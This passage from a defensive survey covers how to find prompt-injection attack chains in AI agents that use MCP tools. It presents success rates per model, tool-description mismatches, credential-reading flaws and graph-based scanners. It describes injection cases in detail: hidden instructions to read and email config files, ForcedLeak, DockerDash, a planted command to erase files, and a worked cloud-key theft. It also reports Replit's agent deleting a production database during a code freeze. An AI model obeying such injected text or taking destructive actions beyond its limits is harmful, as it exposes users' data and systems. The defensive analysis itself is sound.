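Zhao and colleagues built ten chains to test whether confirmed tools could form working attacks. Each chain had one tool to bring in the attacker's instructions, one to read private data and one to send that data out. Nine chains combined tools from different servers at random, and the tenth used three tools from a single Microsoft 365 server. The team set Cursor to act without asking for approval, then made an ordinary request that led the agent to the attacker's text. They tried each chain ten times.

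Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The most reliable chain, which fetched a web page, read a local file and emailed the file's contents, worked eight times out of ten. The Microsoft 365 chain worked three times. The chain that never worked was supposed to read a web page, look up entries on a work-planning board and publish them as the name of a folder in a music collection. The team concluded that models are easier to lead through tools whose functions fit together.

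Running an agent without approval favours the attacker, but it isn't unusual. Zhao and colleagues cite Anthropic usage statistics in which about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced users let the agent approve all its own actions.

The team then tried the web page, file and email chain in five applications with seven model settings. It used three versions of the attacker's text: a forceful command, a polite request and an encoded message. Each combination had five attempts. Adding up the results gives these totals:

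| Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 75 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 75 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 of 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 of 75 |
| Cursor's automatic choice | 9 of 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 of 75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45 of 60 |

The same three tools were harmless in every test with GPT-5 and dangerous in most tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The application sometimes mattered too, as nine of GPT-4.1's twelve failures to resist happened in Codex. Two models had no failures, but these models are now old and the tests used only three versions of the attacker's text, so the results don't show that either would resist an attacker who kept trying new wordings. The tools' labels are the same for all seven models because they describe what the tools permit, and an operator can change the model without changing the tools.

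### Descriptions that do not match the code

A language model that reads a tool's description correctly will still assign the wrong label if the description is wrong. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, measured how often descriptions are wrong. They built DCIChecker, which finds each tool in a server's Python code, extracts its description and collects the code behind it. It follows calls to other functions in the same project up to three levels deep and separately lists sensitive operations, such as network requests.

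DCIChecker then prompts a language model twice to compare the description with the code, once to check whether they are consistent and once to check whether they are inconsistent, because the wording affects the answer. In tests on real tools, the first prompt alone missed more than half of the mismatches, and about a fifth of the mismatches reported using only the second were false. If the two answers differ, DCIChecker uses a third prompt to have the model weigh the reasons for each and decide.

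The team examined 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers. Of these tools, 2,170 had no description, so a scanner that reads descriptions would have only the name and input schema to use. DCIChecker reported a mismatch in 1,907 of the remaining 17,030 tools (11.2%). These mismatches appeared on 775 servers (35%), but 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of them. An analyst who finds one inaccurate description on a server therefore has good reason to check the others there.

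In the most common kind of mismatch (35.4%), the description overstated what the code could do. A scanner that relies on such a description may give the tool a label it shouldn't have, which leads to a false alarm. In 24.8% of mismatches, the main problem was that the description omitted an effect, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere. These omissions are more serious for a chain search because they can lead to missing labels.

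For example, one tool was described as converting a "local PDF file" to text, but its code uploaded the file to an outside service. A scanner that read only the description could miss that the file leaves the machine, although an attacker could not necessarily read it on that service. Another tool was described as repeating a message, but it also returned a secret key from the server's settings. According to its description, a third tool asked the user for approval before placing orders on a financial exchange, but its code submitted them immediately. A scanner that relied on this description would wrongly record an approval step.

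To check DCIChecker's accuracy, Shi and colleagues reviewed 200 tools it had judged inconsistent and 200 it had judged consistent. They found eight false alarms and five missed mismatches, and report that it detects 97.5% of mismatches. That figure is too high for the full collection, where DCIChecker judged far more tools consistent than inconsistent. If it was wrong about 2.5% of the 15,123 tools it judged consistent, as in the sample, it missed about 380 mismatches and detected roughly 83%. This estimate is uncertain because it is based on only five missed mismatches.

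The team created 40 test tools that secretly sent data elsewhere. DCIChecker detected all 40. Bandit, a general security scanner for Python code, flagged 31, and Snyk's Agent Scan raised an alert of medium or higher severity for five. Neither Bandit nor Agent Scan was designed to compare descriptions with code, so this isn't a fair test of their overall quality. But it does show that a low-risk result from Agent Scan is weak evidence that a tool has no hidden outbound connection.

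### Access to files outside a tool's purpose

An accurate description may still leave out how far the tool can reach. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) examined tools that can open files well outside their apparent purpose. A local MCP server usually runs with all the file permissions of the user who started it. If the server doesn't check the file path it receives, an attacker who influences that path can get the tool to open a private key or a password file.

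The team listed 21,097 servers from nine registries but could assess only some of them. It tried to start 7,222 local open-source servers. Most of those written in Python or for Node, which runs JavaScript, started, but only 23.5% of those in Go and 11.9% of those in Rust did. Running tools therefore provides much less evidence about Go and Rust servers than about Python and Node servers.

After this stage, the team used a language model to classify 4,806 servers by purpose and by whether they appeared to access files. It flagged 787 (16.4%) that seemed to access files even though their main purpose was something else. A flag is only a reason to look more closely, because many programs save files as part of their normal work and the team did not measure the accuracy of this step.

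For stronger evidence, the team estimated which folders each suspicious tool needed and planted a fake credential outside them. It then ran three tests:

1. With no sandbox, it gave the tool a path to the fake credential and checked whether the contents came back.
2. In a sandbox limited to the folders the tool needed, it checked whether a normal request still worked.
3. In the same sandbox, it repeated the malicious request and checked that the credential did not come back.

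The second test guards against an estimate so narrow that the tool can't do its job. The team confirmed 150 cases, 136 by finding the exact text of the planted credential in the response. It confirmed the other 14 in other ways, such as by finding a file the tool had written. This is strong evidence that the tools could open those files. It is less certain whether they should have been able to, because the team did not measure how accurately it estimated what each tool needed.

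One confirmed case was in Anthropic's Git server. Its `git_add` tool prepares files for the next saved version of a project, and its `git_diff_staged` tool displays the changes waiting to be saved. The server did not check that the files given to `git_add` were inside the project, so an attacker could have the agent add a private key from elsewhere on the machine and then display it as a change. A scanner reading the descriptions would have labelled `git_add` as changing state and `git_diff_staged` as reading the project. Until Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.14, the two tools together could reveal sensitive files anywhere the user's account had access.

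## How are chains across tools, servers and credentials found?

An attacker could steal a private key through Anthropic's Git server only by using `git_add` and `git_diff_staged` together, and the labels on the two tools don't show how they combine. To find chains, a scanner must also work out how text, data and access can pass from one part of the configuration to another. It can record these connections in a graph and search for routes from an outsider's text to harm.

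### Building the graph

The nodes of the graph are the agents, contexts, tools, data stores and credentials from the inventory. The edges show what can pass between them:

| Edge | From | To | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool result | Tool | Context | The text of a web page enters the context |
| Tool argument | Context | Tool | The model puts a customer's phone number in an email |
| Memory write | Context | Data store | The agent saves a note about a supplier |
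| Memory read | Data store | Context | The note enters the context of next week's session |
| Handoff | Context | Another agent's context | A research agent passes its summary to an operations agent |

Further edges link each tool to the stores it can read or write, each store to the credentials kept in it, and each credential to whatever it gives access to.

An analyst usually can't predict which memories an agent will use. *MemLineage* (2026), which proposes a way to track where an agent's memories came from, describes a typical arrangement in which the host or the agent writes entries to a store and a search step picks some of them to add to the next prompt. The selection depends on the request, so the graph needs an edge from the whole store to every context that reads from it.

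*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar graph of users, agents, tools and databases, but its system builds it while the agents run. In its example, a user asks a messaging agent to read a new text message. The graph starts with the user and the messaging agent, and gains a third node when that agent contacts a system settings agent. A configuration scan has to include the link between the two agents from the start, because any future message could contain instructions to use it. The runtime system also clears its graph at the end of each round, whereas a configuration scan has to keep edges for memories that last between sessions.

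### Why tools on separate servers are connected

An MCP host connects separately to each server, but the model links the servers even if they exchange nothing with each other. The host puts every server's tools in one list, and the results of all tool calls go into the same context, which the model uses to choose the next tool and its arguments. Text from one server can therefore determine what the agent asks another server to do.

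Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a lack of "context-tool isolation", meaning nothing prevents text returned by one tool from influencing calls to another. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) also lists the problem among the weaknesses of the MCP specification, which doesn't define isolation boundaries between servers.

Zhao and colleagues give an example with three servers. A user asks for the latest social media posts about a security conference, and the agent retrieves them with `get_posts`. One post contains instructions for AI assistants to perform a "routine diagnostic" by reading the local file `mcp.json` and sending its contents to an email address. The agent reads the file through a second server and sends the email through a third. The attacker had no access to the three servers and didn't need to know which ones the user had connected.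 However, the attack works only if the agent has tools that can carry out the instructions.

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists other such combinations, such as a database query tool followed by an email tool. Each tool may comply with a company's security policy on its own, so a reviewer who approves servers one at a time can approve every part of a chain.

The shared context also keeps the graph small. The scanner links each tool to the context with one edge for arguments and one for results, so 50 tools need 100 edges. Linking every tool directly to every other would take 2,450.

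### The search

The scanner starts from the places where outsiders can supply text, then follows the edges:

1. Mark every context that an outsider's text can enter.
2. Mark every tool that an agent can call from a marked context.
3. Mark each store these tools can read as "readable" and each store they can write to as "writable".
4. If a readable store contains a credential that the attacker could use, mark whatever the credential opens as readable or writable, depending on its permissions.
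5. Mark every context that reads a writable store or receives a handoff from a marked context.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until a full round adds no new marks.

A mark on a context means it could contain the attacker's text. The scanner assumes that the model will follow that text, so the result is an over-approximation. If a guard such as an approval prompt covers an edge, the scanner keeps the edge and records the guard beside it, because some guards only make a chain less likely.

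Step 4 depends on whether the attacker could use the credential. The agent might send it out through an outbound tool, so that the attacker can log in from another machine, or use it directly, for example by running a command. *MCPXKIT* (2025) points out that agents often keep access tokens in local configuration files, where a simple reading tool can expose them.

To find data theft, the scanner must also track where private data could go. When a marked context can read a sensitive store, the scanner adds the store's name to the context. It then carries the name along memory writes, memory reads and handoffs, as it does with the attacker's text. It reports a possible leak if a marked context has both the name of a sensitive store and an outbound tool. For other kinds of damage, it only has to find a marked tool that can do harm, such as one that deletes files.

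The search always ends because the graph has a finite number of possible marks and the scanner never removes one. Every round except the last adds at least one mark, so a graph with *n* possible marks needs at most *n* + 1 rounds.

*Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*, a 2002 paper by Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, uses the same argument for attacks on computer networks. The argument assumes what they call monotonicity: nothing an attacker does takes away the ability to do something else. They found this plausible for nearly all network attacks, and where it isn't strictly true, the model is usually still close enough to be useful.

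A scanner that treats a whole session as one context can report a leak that can't happen if the agent loses tools during the session, as Meta's Rule of Two allows. For example, the agent might give up its outbound tools before it opens private data. The analyst can avoid this false alarm by splitting the session into two contexts, with a handoff from the first to the second but none back. The attacker's text can then reach both contexts, but private data enters only the second, which has no outbound tool.

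### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to deploy a customer-support agent with these six tools:

| Tool | What it does | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | Reads a customer's support request | Untrusted input |
| `fetch_url` | Retrieves a web page | Untrusted input, outbound |
| `query_crm` | Searches 40,000 customer records | Sensitive data |
| `read_file` | Reads files in a home directory | Sensitive data |
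| `reply_to_ticket` | Sends a reply to the customer | Outbound |
| `post_internal_note` | Writes a note that only staff can read | Changes state |

The home directory contains a key to the company's cloud account. The key opens a store of backups, which none of the six tools mentions. The scanner adds its marks in this order:

| Step | New marks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's context | Tickets and web pages contain outsiders' text |
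| 2 | All six tools | The agent can call them from that context |
| 3 | Customer records and home directory (readable), internal notes (writable) | The tools can read or write them |
| 4 | Backup store | The key is in the home directory, and an outbound tool can send it to the attacker |
| 5 | None | No other agent reads the notes |

A second round adds nothing, so the search stops.

The agent has two tools that bring in outside text, two that read private data and two that send data out, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 chains. In one, an attacker files a ticket with hidden instructions, and the agent looks up customer records with `query_crm` and sends them to the attacker with `reply_to_ticket`. In another, the agent retrieves the attacker's page with `fetch_url`, opens the cloud key with `read_file`, and uses `fetch_url` again to request a second page with the key in the address.

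Four of the eight chains use `read_file`, and an attacker could use any of them to get the cloud key and then the backups. If the company considered only the tools, it would see that the attacker could reach the customer records and the home directory, but it would miss the backups. These might contain older copies of the customer records, or data from systems unrelated to customer support. The analyst has to check whether the key can delete backups as well as read them, and whether the cloud account accepts the key from outside the company's network. If the account doesn't, the attacker would need another way to use the key, and the scanner shouldn't mark the backup store as reachable until the analyst finds one.

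Some chains require more of the attacker than others. `reply_to_ticket` sends its reply to the customer who filed the ticket, so an attacker who controls only a web page would also have to file a ticket, perhaps with a link to the page, to receive data that way. The scanner still reports these chains because anyone can file a ticket.

The result also depends on who can write to each store. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* describes a case called ForcedLeak, in which an attacker used a form on a company's website to create a customer record containing instructions. When an employee asked Salesforce's agent to process the record, the agent searched for sensitive records and sent them out in an image URL. If the support company has a similar form, `query_crm` can also bring in outside text, and its agent would then have three input tools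 and 12 chains.

The internal notes are harmless in the table because no other agent reads them. Suppose the company later adds a second agent that reads the notes every evening and can issue refunds. The scanner would mark the second agent's context in step 5 and its refund tool in the next round. An attacker could file a ticket that gets the support agent to write a note, and the note could get the second agent to issue a refund. The two agents share no tools and have separate contexts, so an analyst examining each agent alone could miss this chain. If the second agent could also email customers, customer records could leak through it even if the company had removed both outbound tools from the first agent.

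### Why the scanner doesn't test every combination

Invariant Labs (2025) argues that securing an agent requires considering the "power set" of its tools, meaning every possible combination. Six tools have 2⁶ = 64 combinations, including the empty one, and 30 tools have more than a billion. A scanner can still account for all of them without testing each one.

This is possible because adding a tool never removes a chain. Any chain that exists in a smaller set of tools also exists in the full set, so the scanner only needs to search the full set. In the support example, 30 of the 64 combinations contain at least one complete chain for stealing data. But all 30 contain at least one of four small sets:

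- `fetch_url` and `query_crm`;
- `fetch_url` and `read_file`;
- `read_ticket`, `query_crm` and `reply_to_ticket`;
- `read_ticket`, `read_file` and `reply_to_ticket`.

The other tools in those combinations add nothing that is necessary for the theft.

Network security researchers had already addressed this problem with attack graphs, which show how an intruder could combine several weaknesses to move through a network. An early version, described in Phillips and Swiler's *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, could examine the risk to one asset or every possible consequence of a successful attack, which is very close to estimating a blast radius.

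Some early analysis tools gave each possible state of the whole network its own node, much like testing each combination of an agent's tools separately. Ammann and colleagues cite a test in which one such tool took two hours to analyze five machines and eight types of attack, producing a graph with 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. They calculated that their own method would need at most 229 nodes, because it has one node for each fact, such as "the attacker has access to this machine". Their worst-case bound on the running time is proportional to the number of possible attack steps times the square of the number of facts.

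Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006), in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, wrote the attack steps as logical rules. Their program is based on MulVAL, a network security analyser that takes facts about a configuration and applies the rules until it has derived everything it can. They generated graphs for networks of 1,000 fully connected machines on an ordinary computer of the time. In the same notation, part of step 5 of the agent search could be:

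```
marked(Context) :-
    reads(Context, Store),
    attackerCanWrite(Store).
```

The rule marks a context if it reads a store that the attacker can write to. Because the search is written as rules, an analyst can add a new kind of edge by writing another rule, without changing the rest of the program.

Finding everything an attacker can reach is much easier than listing every route. Ou and colleagues note that the number of routes can grow exponentially even in a small graph, and an earlier MulVAL program that listed each route separately had this problem on a real network of only 20 machines. The same could happen with agents that share several memory stores and pass work to one another. A scanner can avoid this by recording the reason for each mark, then working backwards from a harmful result to produce one example chain.

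Ammann and colleagues describe a way to find a chain with no unnecessary steps. It isn't always the shortest chain, because finding the shortest is an NP-complete problem, and no known method solves such problems quickly in every case. For an agent with a few dozen tools, an analyst is unlikely to notice the difference.

### Toxic flow analysis

Invariant Labs, by then the research division of Snyk, named the agent version of this search "toxic flow analysis" in July 2025. Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes two steps. The program first builds a graph of the sequences in which an agent could use its tools, with labels for trust, sensitivity and the ability to send data out. It then finds and scores the sequences that would violate security. The method can also use data recorded while agents are running.

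According to Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems*, the graph also includes the outside systems the tools reach, and its labels show whether an untrusted party can influence a step and whether the step crosses a trust boundary. In Snyk's example, an agent reads GitHub issues and can send web requests to any address. An attacker files an issue claiming that a bug can be diagnosed only by sending the project's configuration files to an outside analysis service.

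Invariant Labs doesn't mention attack graphs in its announcement, but its method has the same basic structure. The main difference is that an intruder in a network usually needs a particular weakness to get from one machine to the next, such as an unpatched program or a badly configured folder. In an agent, the same weakness connects all the tools in a context, because any text the model reads could influence any call it makes.

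Invariant Labs also made the doubtful claim that toxic flow analysis was the first principled approach to reducing the attack surface of AI applications, since a related method had appeared in June. In *ATAG*, Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025) extended MulVAL to applications with several agents by adding facts about each agent's tools, its contact with the internet, and the links between agents, including short-term and long-term memory. They used the extended version to generate attack graphs for a trip planner and an automated email responder.

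ATAG also uses a database of known attacks on particular versions of language models. This can make its graphs more specific, but they could omit attacks that nobody has recorded for a model. Toxic flow analysis starts from what the tools permit, so it doesn't depend on such a database.

Neither Invariant Labs' announcement nor Snyk's later account gives the search algorithm, the scoring formula or any measure of accuracy. Snyk lists several factors that can affect a score, including how sensitive the data is, how easy the attack would be and where the data could go, but not their weights. Part of the analysis runs on Snyk's servers, so an outsider can't fully reconstruct it from the program on the user's machine. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (November 2025) rated the method "Assess" and described it as promising but still at an early stage.

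Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* defines a "data leak" flow as one that requires an untrusted-input tool, a sensitive-data tool and an outbound tool, though one tool may have all three roles. By this definition, the support agent has all eight chains. But the definition covers only tools, so a scanner could apply it correctly and still not report that the cloud key leads to the backups.

The reference gives this result the code TF001. Gearscope (2026), a review site, lists codes W015 to W020 for toxic flows in a version it tested in May 2026, so an analyst comparing old and new reports may see different codes for similar findings. By default, the scanner shows only the top three tools that could take part in a flow, according to a copy of Snyk's documentation on the website MCP Directory. Adding `--full-toxic-flows` removes this limit.

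### Chains that need no private data

Invariant Labs also defines a "destructive" flow, which needs only an untrusted-input tool and a tool that can do irreversible damage, such as deleting a file or sending money. These chains can be shorter than data-theft chains because the attacker's text only has to reach a context with a dangerous tool, and no data has to be read or sent out.

Untrusted input that leads to code execution is especially serious, so the scanner should link any tool that runs code to every file and network address that the tool's account and sandbox let it reach. In the DockerDash case, an attacker published a Docker image (a packaged program) with instructions hidden in its metadata. When Docker's AI assistant inspected the image, it ran the attacker's commands on the developer's machine.

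DockerDash is one of several cases in a 2026 analysis by Noma Security, a company that sells security for AI agents. Help Net Security reports that Noma examined hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills for eight kinds of risky capability and identified five dangerous patterns:

| Noma's pattern | How it appears in the graph | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data leakage | Outside text leads to private data and then to an outbound tool | Poisoned software documentation gets a coding agent to copy local files into a GitHub issue |
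| Trusted data as an attack vector | An outsider can write to a store that the agent trusts | ForcedLeak |
| Supply-chain compromise | Outside text leads to code execution | DockerDash |
| Autonomous destruction | The agent can use a destructive tool without approval | Replit's coding agent deletes a production database |
| Discreet financial fraud | A memory write leads to a payment tool | An insider edits an agent's memory to schedule small, regular transfers |

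In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a database containing more than 1,200 executive records during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to make changes. No attacker was involved. A search that starts from untrusted-input tools could miss this risk, because the agent may have a destructive tool without reading outside text. To include any damage the agent could do by mistake, an analyst can mark every context at the start and run the same search.

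An incident that month with Amazon Q, a coding assistant, shows another limit of starting from the tools. According to Security Boulevard's *The Half of Agent Security You’re Not Governing* (2026), a hacker used a GitHub pull request to insert a prompt into the assistant's code editor extension. The prompt told the agent to erase the user's files and delete resources in Amazon's cloud. Because the prompt was part of the extension, the agent didn't need an untrusted-input tool to receive it. The graph should therefore include extensions, skills and instruction files as possible sources of an attacker's text, especially if they update automatically.

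The agent in the Amazon Q incident had all three properties listed in Meta's Rule of Two, because it processed text from an outsider, could reach a cloud account and could delete what was in it. Security Boulevard argues that the incident is a counterexample to the rule, since the agent sent no data out and so had only two of the properties. This misreads the rule, which also counts changes of state. The incident does fall outside the lethal trifecta, which covers only data theft.

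Noma's figures suggest that these capabilities are common:

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| MCP servers in organisations with high-risk capabilities | 76% |
| Popular skills with at least one risky characteristic | 62% |
| MCP servers that can change state or data | 60% |
| Skills that can change state or data | 57% |
| Popular MCP servers that allow arbitrary code execution | About 25% |
| MCP servers with external communication that also have untrusted input and sensitive data access | About 50% |

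If the last figure is right, about half of the servers that can send data out also have the other tools needed for a leak, as the GitHub server did. The rest may still become part of a chain when a user connects them to an agent that has the missing tools.

These figures come from Noma, a vendor with an interest in showing that the risk is widespread, and neither article gives the exact sample size or the accuracy of Noma's labels. The figures also aren't directly comparable with the 27.2% of servers on which Zhao and colleagues confirmed a capability, because Zhao and colleagues tested for three capabilities related to data theft, while Noma looked for eight kinds of risk.

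The figures on changing state don't support Security Boulevard's further conclusion from them that most agents in companies can cause irreversible damage. They count servers and skills rather than agents, and they include actions that are easy to undo, such as adding a label to a ticket. To tell whether a particular agent could do lasting damage, an analyst has to check which state-changing tools the search marked and whether their effects can be reversed.

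## What does reading the source code add?

To search for chains, a scanner needs a list of each agent's tools, the agents it can hand work to, and the memory stores and approval rules that apply. For Dana's assistant, an analyst can get most of this from the settings file and the servers. Developers who write their own agents often put this information in code instead, where a scan of settings files won't find it. The code also shows what a tool does with its arguments, which can let an attacker do more than the tool's description suggests.

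### Agents defined in code

The two-agent program by Wang and colleagues, in which a research agent can hand work to an operations agent, looks like this in simplified form:

```
memory = SQLiteSession("mem.db")
send_email = HostedMCPTool("...", require_approval="always")

ops_agent = Agent("OpsAgent", tools=[send_email])
research_agent = Agent("ResearchAgent", tools=[web_search],
                       handoffs=[handoff(ops_agent)])

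Runner.run(research_agent, user_request, session=memory)
```

The program is in the style of OpenAI's Agents SDK, one of several frameworks (libraries for building agents). Everything the analyst needs to know is in the function arguments. `tools` lists the tools an agent can call, `handoffs` lists the agents it can pass work to, `session` sets which memory it uses, and `require_approval` sets whether a person must confirm an email.

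Nothing in the program calls `web_search` or `send_email` directly. The framework offers the tools to the model and calls whichever ones the model chooses, so an analyser that follows only ordinary function calls would find no route from the web search to the email tool. An analyser also needs separate rules for each framework, because LangGraph describes an agent as a graph of nodes and edges, while CrewAI uses agents, tasks and crews.

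### Taint analysis with a model in the middle

Taint analysis follows untrusted values through a program to check whether they can reach a dangerous operation. Analysts call the places where these values enter "sources" and the dangerous operations "sinks". Suppose a web application takes a file name from a visitor, adds it to a command and runs the command. The analyser marks the file name as tainted, then marks the command because it contains the file name. It reports a finding when the command reaches the function that runs it. If the program first checks the name against a list of permitted files, the analyser can remove the mark.

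This works because the code shows how the program makes each value from earlier ones. A call to a language model has no such code. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*, write the call as

*o* = *M*(*T*[*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ])

where *T* is a prompt template, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the values the program inserts into it, *M* is the model and *o* is the output. Nothing in the program determines which of the inserted values affect *o*. The team reports that two widely used analysers, CodeQL and Semgrep, treat the model's output as opaque and so lose any flow that passes through it. In one vulnerability in the OpenClaw assistant, an attacker's message enters the prompt, the model turns it into a command, and the program runs the command. An analyser that stops at the model would miss this.

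Mainstream tools have started to cover part of the route. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0 adds Kotlin 2.4.0 support and AI prompt injection detection* (2026) announces a check that looks for JavaScript and TypeScript programs that put untrusted user values into a model's system prompt, which normally contains the developer's instructions. The check covers the route into the model, but not from the model's output to a tool. Agents also have sources of untrusted input that ordinary web applications lack. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) lists earlier memory entries, skill descriptions and files in the agent's workspace.

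An analyser can restore the missing link by assuming that everything in the prompt affects the output. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on calls from 2,103 families of related open-source repositories and found that 12–14% of the values inserted into the prompts had no visible effect on the output. Each of these values produces a false link, which can spread through the rest of the program.

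Both teams offer a more selective method. Xu, Cheng and colleagues sort the relationship between each inserted value and the output into 25 categories, from exact copying to no effect. In their taint-analysis test, this method had an F1 score, which combines precision and completeness, of 81.7%, compared with 47.5% for assuming that everything affects the output. Sightline measures the model's attention to each value during a recorded call. When set to miss about 1% of real links, it removed 44–66% of the false ones.

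However, both methods need the model's output for particular inputs, so they are more useful for testing and monitoring than for a scan before deployment. A model might ignore the signature on one support ticket, then follow instructions that an attacker puts in the signature of the next. Sightline's 1% figure also assumes that new calls resemble the ones used to set its threshold, and an attacker can choose text that breaks this assumption. Sightline let no attacks through in a test on one agent, but for a blast radius estimate, it is safer to assume that anything in the context can affect any tool call.

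### How AgentFlow builds and searches its graphs

AgentFlow, which Wang and colleagues presented in July 2026, makes this assumption. It recognises 143 constructs from five Python frameworks, such as `Agent(...)` and `handoff(...)`, and traces each name back to its definition. For example, it links `send_email` in an agent's tool list to the email tool and its approval rule.

AgentFlow organises the results into three graphs with the same nodes: agents, prompts, models, tools, memory stores and control policies such as approval rules. The component graph records which parts belong to which agent. The control-flow graph records which tools an agent can call, which agents it can hand work to, and any approvals along the way. The data-flow graph records where text can travel through prompts, tool arguments, tool results, messages between agents or memory.

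The example program produces these links:

| Code | Component graph | Control-flow graph | Data-flow graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tools=[web_search]` | Research agent – web search | Research agent → web search | Query to the tool, results back to the agent |
| `handoff(ops_agent)` | Research agent – operations agent | Research agent → operations agent | Message from the research agent to the operations agent |
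| `tools=[send_email]` with approval | Operations agent – email tool – approval rule | Operations agent → approval rule → email tool | Text of the email to the tool, result back to the agent |
| `session=memory` | Agents – memory store | None | Text into memory and back out |

AgentFlow then searches for risks with a prompt-to-tool query. It looks for a prompt *p*, an agent *a* and a sensitive tool *c* that meet three conditions:

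1. *p* ⇝data *a*: text from the prompt can reach the agent, either directly or through other agents and memory.
2. *a* ⇝ctrl *c*: the agent can cause the tool to run, either directly or through other agents.
3. (*a*, *c*) ∈ *E*arg: the agent can supply the tool's arguments itself.

The full set of findings for a program *P* is therefore

P2T(*P*) = {(*p*, *a*, *c*) | *p* ⇝data *a*, *a* ⇝ctrl *c*, (*a*, *c*) ∈ *E*arg}

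In the example, let *p* be the research agent's prompt, *a* the operations agent and *c* the email tool. Text from the prompt can reach the operations agent through the handoff, which satisfies the first condition. The operations agent can call the email tool and write its arguments, which satisfies the other two. The research agent can also trigger an email by handing work over, but it can't write the tool's arguments, so the third condition rules it out as *a*. The finding therefore identifies the agent that would send the email.

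The finding remains despite the approval rule, because the control-flow path passes through the rule and still reaches the tool. An analyst has to notice the rule and decide how much protection it gives.

The query starts from prompts and instructions, but an indirect injection usually arrives in a tool's results. The graph already contains the edges needed to search for such injections, so an analyst could apply the same three conditions starting from the results of tools that read untrusted input.

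### How accurate AgentFlow's findings are

Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 Python projects from GitHub that used one of the five frameworks. The median analysis took about 14 seconds. AgentFlow reported 4,357 findings in 238 projects (4.4%), or about 18 per affected project. The findings involved tools for sending data out in 129 projects, accessing files in 74, querying databases in 42, and running commands or code in 41. Some projects had findings in more than one category.

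Two of the authors read the code behind 100 findings and judged 73 to be real vulnerabilities. In 25 of the other 27, AgentFlow had found a valid path but misclassified the tool at the end of it. In 13 of these cases the tool only read files, in 7 it ran read-only database queries, and in 5 it was a restricted tool, such as a calculator, that couldn't run arbitrary code.

The 73% figure may be too pessimistic for a blast radius estimate, because a tool that only reads files or queries a database can still be the step in an attack chain that accesses sensitive data. Whether those 20 findings are false alarms depends on what the files and databases contained, and on whether the agent also had an outbound tool. But the verdicts came from reading code rather than running attacks, so a "real" finding doesn't mean that a model would follow an injection.

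They also read the code of 100 agents that had privileged tools but no findings, and identified nine missed risks. The main causes were developers' own wrappers around commands or groups of tools, tools that the program attaches while running, and some ways of connecting tools in LangGraph.

This doesn't mean that AgentFlow's recall, the share of all real risks that it reports, is 91%. Estimating recall also requires the number of unreported agents that have privileged tools, which the paper doesn't give. Suppose AgentFlow had correctly flagged 300 agents. If another 1,000 agents had privileged tools but no findings, a 9% rate would mean about 90 missed agents and a recall of 77%. With 10,000 such agents, it would mean about 900 missed agents and a recall of 25%. The two audits also use different units, since one counts findings and the other counts agents, and one agent can have many findings.

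### How Agent Audit combines code and settings

Some developers will also want to check for exposed keys and careless MCP settings in the same scan. Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), in *AGENT AUDIT*, present an open-source program that does this with four scanners:

- A code scanner traces tainted values through Python functions and looks for user input in system prompts.
- A credential scanner searches for keys, passwords and tokens.
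- A settings scanner reads nine MCP configuration formats and looks for problems such as broad file access, unverified servers and missing sandboxes.
- A privilege scanner looks for programs that have administrator rights or start other programs without a sandbox.

Agent Audit has rules for two problems in Dana's settings file: the file server's access to her whole home folder and the plain-text GitHub token. It reports such problems separately, so the analyst still has to notice that the file server could expose the token.

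Agent Audit gives each finding a confidence score. A possible code flaw starts at 0.90 if it is in a function the developer has marked as a tool, because a model may choose the tool's arguments, and at 0.55 elsewhere. If the code appears to make the value safe, Agent Audit multiplies the score by 0.20. It marks findings at 0.92 or above as needing immediate action and hides those below 0.30, so a possible flaw in a tool could fall from 0.90 to 0.18 and disappear from the report.

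Agent Audit counts quoting a value before putting it into a command as a safeguard, which makes sense if the code quotes it properly. But it also counts `isinstance()`, which only checks a value's type. Malicious and harmless commands are both text, so checking that a value is text would not stop an attack.

The team tested Agent Audit on its own benchmark of 22 samples with 42 known vulnerabilities. Agent Audit found 40 and raised six false alarms, all from its rules for MCP settings. Semgrep found 10 and Bandit found 11, with no false alarms. The paper lists only 26 misses for Bandit, for a total of 37 vulnerabilities rather than 42, so Bandit's published recall of 29.7% may not be comparable with the other tools' recall.

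Much of Agent Audit's lead comes from its wider coverage. Ten of the 42 vulnerabilities were in MCP settings, which Semgrep doesn't cover, and 12 were exposed credentials, of which Semgrep found one. The benchmark is also small, and the team that built the scanner chose the samples. Still, Agent Audit scanned about 22,000 lines of code in less than a second, so a developer can run it after every change.

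Agent Audit's main technical limit is that it follows a tainted value only within one function. If a tool passes a file name to a helper function that runs a command, Agent Audit can lose track of the file name.

### Flaws inside server code

*Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes how MCP servers typically unpack a tool's arguments, check them and pass them through several helper functions before using them. The paper's analyser, MCP-BiFlow, follows values across functions, both from a tool's arguments to dangerous operations and from outside content or private data to the tool's output.

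The team's example is a tool that fetches web pages. Its code sends a network request to the address given in the arguments and returns the page's text to the model, so an analyst can confirm the "outbound" and "untrusted input" labels without relying on the tool's description.

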